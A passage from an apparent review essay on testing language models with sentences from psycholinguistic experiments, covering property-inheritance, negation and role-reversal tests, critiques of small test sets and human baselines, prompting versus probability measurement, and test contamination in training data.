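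They also varied how similar the wrong concept was to the right one. For *has striped patterns*, where the right answer is a zebra, the alternatives were a horse, a deer, a giraffe and a bat, which was chosen at random. Models did well when the alternative was random but much worse when it was similar. The best of the 22 models, GPT-J, ranked the right concept above all four alternatives only 53% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

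The harder items introduce a made-up animal, such as a *wug*, to see whether a model can pass a property on to something new. The hardest add a second made-up animal as a distraction:

| Test | Example | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real animals | A robin (or penguin) can fly. | 67.1% |
| New word | A wug is a robin (or penguin). Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug (or dax) can fly. | 59.2% |
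| Distraction in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug (or dax) can fly. | 47.2% |

The score of 68.9% overstates how well models can pass a property on, because some of the successes were accidental. When a model had wrongly preferred the penguin in the plain version, it still chose correctly in the *wug* version 41.3% of the time, even though it lacked the knowledge needed to infer the answer.

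The distraction lowered accuracy most when it came just before the conclusion, especially in autoregressive models. GPT-J scored 26.2 points below chance, even though the researchers counted only properties that it had matched to the right real animal. Roughly three times out of four, it gave the property to whichever new animal the text had mentioned last, which points to a systematic error. The distraction affected larger autoregressive models more than smaller ones, another case of inverse scaling. On a small sample, every version of GPT-3 also scored below chance. Misra and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so how much the distraction would affect human readers is unknown.

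### Examples, instructions and a change of question

The COMPS study tested models without instructions or practice, whereas experimenters usually give people both. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) therefore gave 12 models up to six worked examples, with and without instructions, before the hardest items.

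If the first animal mentioned is the right answer in every worked example, a model can learn to choose the first animal instead of learning the intended task. The researchers made one set of examples in which the first animal was always right and another in which the last one was. They then tested the models on items where the shortcut gave the right answer and on items where it gave the wrong one.

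On the original items, the examples raised average scores from chance to about the level of the models' knowledge of the real animals. Instructions without examples left average scores at chance.

The researchers then turned the same material into a question. Given that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, the model had to choose which of them has a flat tail. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B often chose according to the animals' position in the examples, and their scores sometimes fell below chance when this shortcut gave the wrong answer. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B remained well above chance on average. Because the question format has the model choose between the two names, a tendency to pick the first or last name can directly determine the answer. The original format scores the property instead, which makes the shortcut harder to apply.

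Instruction tuning made models more robust, and all four instruction-tuned models scored above chance in both formats. But OLMo-7B-Instruct still favored the first animal, even after six examples in which the last animal was the correct answer. The improvement on the original items shows that testing a model without examples can underestimate its ability. A high score in one format may not carry over to another, as the results on the questions show.

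### Tracking boxes and keys

In *Can You Follow Me?*, Yang and Ettinger (2023) designed a diagnostic for how well chat models keep track of changes over a conversation. The prompt described 10 boxes and 10 keys. At each step someone opened a box and took a key, and ChatGPT had to list whether each box was open and whether the person had each key, 20 true-or-false values in all. After two worked examples, it got 92% of the values right but produced a completely correct list only 22% of the time. A model that got each value right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole list about 19% of the time, so the gap is not very surprising. The 92% also overstates how well ChatGPT tracked the changes, since only two values change at each step and copying the previous list gets most of them right. When Yang and Ettinger skipped the early steps and told ChatGPT the resulting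 situation, it produced a perfect list 46% of the time. The number of updates was therefore a large part of the difficulty, even though the whole conversation was still available to the model.

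## Objections to testing models with sentences written for people

Psychologists wrote the sentences in Ettinger's tests for laboratory volunteers, and most criticism of the tests starts from that fact. Laboratory sentence sets are small, and some of the sentences are strange things to say. People's early brain responses to the sentences don't match their considered answers. People also get instructions and practice that Ettinger did not give BERT.

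### Small sets and statistical power

The simple negation test has only 18 nouns. Ettinger warned that such small sets call for cautious conclusions, because other wordings might give other results. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded two of the sets. They gave GPT-3 a few example pairs, asked for more, and edited the output by hand until they had 750 pairs for negation and 750 for role reversal. The editing was heavy. They threw out 87.5% of the negation output, most of it duplicates. They also built a second negation set of 770 pairs by putting words from a published list of categories into Ettinger's sentence pattern. They named the sets NEG-1500 and ROLE-1500 and tested 22 models on them. BERT's results were:

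| Measure | Model | Original set | Template set | GPT-3 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category in top five (affirmative sentences) | BERT-base | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| | BERT-large | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
| Top prediction changes when *not* is added | BERT-base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| | BERT-large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| Right verb in top five (role reversal) | BERT-base | 27.3% | – | 20.3% |
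| | BERT-large | 37.5% | – | 21.5% |

The larger sets weaken one of Ettinger's positive findings. BERT matched nouns to categories perfectly in her set of 18 nouns, but its performance is far from perfect on hundreds of pairs. The answer key probably explains part of the drop, since people completing a sample of the template sentences gave the listed category only 58.5% of the time. BERT-large's ten-point lead over BERT-base on role reversal, which amounted to nine sentences out of 88, also shrank to about one point.

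Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated the original sets' statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. It was .01 for the negation set and .26 for ROLE-88. These low figures do not by themselves invalidate Ettinger's results, because they describe how well each set can separate the two best models. For negation, the calculation used only the affirmative sentences, where three models tied at 100%, and no test can separate models with identical scores. The template set had a power of only .04 despite its 770 pairs, because its two best models were less than one point apart.

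Detecting BERT's failure on negation takes far less data. Suppose a model had no preference between the true and false endings, so that each of the 18 negative sentences was like a coin toss. The probability of choosing the false ending every time would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.0000038,$$

or about four in a million. This overstates the evidence, because the 18 nouns share nine categories, and a model that goes wrong on one bird will probably go wrong on another. But even nine independent tosses would all come up false only once in 512 tries. The small size matters more for the sentences that Ettinger took from Nieuwland and Kuperberg. If BERT-base got seven of eight natural negative sentences right, a coin would do at least as well about 3.5% of the time. Nor can 18 sentences of one form show that BERT ignores *not* everywhere.

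Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that small test sets may have skewed earlier findings about negation, because most models were more "sensitive" to it on the larger sets. Ettinger used "sensitivity" to mean a preference for the true ending, but they count how often adding *not* changes the top prediction, whatever the new prediction is. BERT-large's top prediction changes from *bird* after *A robin is a* to *robin* after *A robin is not a*. This counts as sensitivity, although *A robin is not a robin* is just as false as *A robin is not a bird*. BERT-base's score could therefore rise from 16.7% to 53.5% even if the model still preferred the false ending every time. Shivagunde and colleagues did not measure preference for the true ending, so their results do not change Ettinger's 0% result on that measure.

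Some of their other figures look like scoring errors. T5-large changed its top prediction in 44.0% of the template pairs but in 0.0% of the GPT-3 pairs. Every version of GPT-2 scored 0% accuracy on the original sets, in figures taken from Lialin and colleagues, but between 11% and 64% on the new ones.

A more basic weakness of ROLE-1500 is that many of its items may have no single answer. When two people completed a sample of 100 sentences, their answers matched the expected verb only 10% of the time, and they agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. The expected verb is the one GPT-3 wrote, not the one people most often gave, as in ROLE-88, and many verbs can follow *which athlete the team had*. Shivagunde and colleagues find it striking that GPT-3 could write these items but not solve them. However, its first guess was right 7.7% of the time, not far below the human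 figure.

### Sentences that nobody would say

People normally deny something only when someone might believe it. *A robin is not a tree* is true, but people rarely have reason to say it. *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) argues that isolated sentences like this are a poor test of negation. Its example is *Birds cannot fly*, which resembles the items in Kassner and Schütze's parallel study. People who call the sentence false imagine a default setting, such as a biology lesson, but someone looking at ostriches could sensibly say it. A model that predicts *fly* may have failed to identify the setting rather than to process *cannot*.

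Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore gave each test sentence a context. In one item, Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw, and the model has to fill in what she does like to do, which could be any verb that makes sense except *draw*. To make the wrong answer likely, they took the excluded verb from the model's own predictions about what Jessica the printer likes to do. They gave some models extra training on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. After this training, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in about 8% of cases, compared with 52% when the first sentence was affirmative and repetition was acceptable. They concluded that their best model understands negation. The evidence for BERT-large was weaker, since even with the extra training it repeated the excluded verb almost 40% of the time when that verb had been its first choice.

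*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) partly replicated the experiment and found two flaws. The affirmative and negative versions differed in more than the negation (*tries to draw as often as possible* versus *doesn't like to draw*). A model also got credit for avoiding the excluded verb even if it would not have used it in the affirmative version.

Their own test starts with items such as *Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____* and keeps only those in which the model repeats the verb. They then alter the wording and count how often the model stops repeating it:

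| Change | Should the model stop? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *isn't happy to* | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| *doesn't like to* | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| Both negations | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| *very happy to* | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

With BERT-large, *isn't happy* stopped the repetition in 44.7% of cases, but *very happy* (last row), which gives no reason to choose another verb, did so almost as often. The result for *isn't happy* therefore does not show that the model grasps negation. RoBERTa-large came closest to the expected pattern, though it still gave the excluded verb in 35.3% of cases with *isn't* and 17.2% with *doesn't*. It also changed its answer too often when both sentences were negative.

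This is a hard test because it uses only items where the model already tended to repeat the verb. Given the clear context that Jessica doesn't like to smoke, BERT-base still predicted that she is happy to smoke in 98.8% of cases.

Odd negations do affect people. In *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, Souza Filho and Hafri (2025) had 75 people judge sentences about colored shapes. People usually take longer to accept a true negative sentence than to reject a false one. When the sentences corrected a robot's mistakes, which gave the denials a purpose, this difference was no longer significant. But the oddness mainly slowed people down. They were right more than 75% of the time in every condition, while BERT chose the false ending in every one of Ettinger's simple negative sentences.

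The objection also applies to some extent to Yoon and colleagues' questions, since a model may treat the *not* in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake. But a model should answer a question truthfully, whereas ranking *bird* above *tree* after *A robin is not a* may be correct as a prediction about text. If models are more likely to treat the *not* as a mistake in very familiar questions, that could also explain why they repeat their more confident answers more often. Researchers could check this by giving the question a purpose, for example by explaining that a teacher needs a wrong option for a quiz. Yoon and colleagues did not do this, so their answer rates alone cannot rule out this explanation.

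### Which human response to match

BERT's preference for *bird* after *A robin is not a* matches the N400 that Fischler and colleagues recorded, but it contradicts people's judgments of whether the sentence is true. BERT therefore looks either very human or plainly wrong, depending on the measure. The same problem arose with role reversal, where GPT-2 small matched the N400 most closely but performed worst at the task.

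Ettinger responds by scoring models against people's considered answers, because the tests measure what information a model uses rather than how human it is. This works well for CPRAG-102 and ROLE-88, where the standard is cloze, itself a measure of prediction, but less well for negation, which Ettinger scores by truth. BERT's score of 0% is good evidence that it does not favor true completions after *not*, but weaker evidence that it predicts these sentences badly, because cloze gives no clear standard for them.

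Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher might demand near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's mistakes. Ettinger mostly avoids this by comparing BERT with measured human answers. The exception is NEG-136, where Ettinger reports no measured human score and the implied one is 100%. But people would have to make many mistakes to score anywhere near BERT's 0%.

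In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. They think a method should be judged by whether it works generally. By that standard, the process that Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B is defective because it can fail on some questions, not because people handle negation differently.

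### Instructions, practice and prompts

Millière and Rathkopf also object that researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having the ability. One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in such sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

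This objection applies in part to Ettinger's tests. The people in Fischler and colleagues' experiment were verifying sentences, so they knew that truth mattered, whereas nothing in BERT's input indicated that it should prefer true endings. A few true negated sentences before each item would have provided a hint. When Ettinger later tried something similar with Misra and Mahowald, the worked examples greatly improved other models' scores on the hardest COMPS items. BERT might benefit less, since its training did not prepare it to follow examples in a prompt.

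Ivanova's *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people and models under the same conditions unless there is a good reason not to. If people need instructions, the model should get them too. But if people do well without practice, a model must also do so before its performance can be called human-level. This requirement counts against BERT, because people understand *A robin is not a bird* without worked examples.

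Chat models raise a further problem, because researchers often have to test them with questions instead of reading their probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. For example, researchers can compare the probabilities of *is* and *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*, or ask the model which word is more likely to come next. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

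That criticism does not apply to Ettinger's original tests, which use probabilities. It applies more to the later tests of commercial models, though only loosely to Yoon and colleagues' questions, which are about the world rather than about sentences. People also use chat models by asking them questions, so a wrong answer matters in practice even if the model's probabilities contain the right information.

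Millière and Rathkopf discuss two other explanations for failure that also matter more for newer models than for BERT. A model may fail because it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning, which is one reason to be cautious about Yoon and colleagues' results. Or one process inside a model may interfere with another, as Zhou and colleagues found with *not*. Such a model has part of the ability, but calling it competent would be generous when the interference makes about half of its answers wrong.

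### Published sentences in the training data

Ettinger put the test files online, so newer models may have trained on them or on the many papers that discuss them, and any high scores could partly reflect memorization. BERT could not have learned from the files, because Google released it before Ettinger posted them.

Models have memorized some published psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four common questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. In another test, the Thematic Apperception Test, people make up stories about pictures. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong signs that Google's Gemini was trained on one of these pictures and its standard interpretations.

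The evidence for sentences from language experiments is more reassuring. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found relatively little overlap between five collections of texts used in reading experiments and two sets of training data. Larger models' surprisal often predicts people's word reading times less well, and this remained true for models trained on data with almost no overlap. However, the overlap check relied mainly on matching strings of words, so it could have missed passages with small changes in wording, and the texts are less famous than the robin example Ettinger used.

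If test sentences leak into a model's training data, its score on negation might not improve. Papers about BERT often give *A robin is not a bird* as an example of a false sentence, so training on them might make *bird* more probable after *A robin is not a*. A chat model trained on the same papers might instead learn to give the expected answer.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the training data of fully open models for test material and replacing any that turns up. But Ivanova warns that changing a single word in a famous item may not be enough, because a model can still associate the new word with the old one. Larger changes can make a test harder in unintended ways. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 keynote lecture, reports that GPT models solve letter puzzles much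 less well when the alphabet is reordered, while people do about as well as before. Millière and Rathkopf describe a reply from the researchers who created the original puzzles, who argue that the new version requires counting, which models do poorly without help. Ettinger's negation items are easier to replace fairly, since new nouns and categories need not add an extra task like counting.
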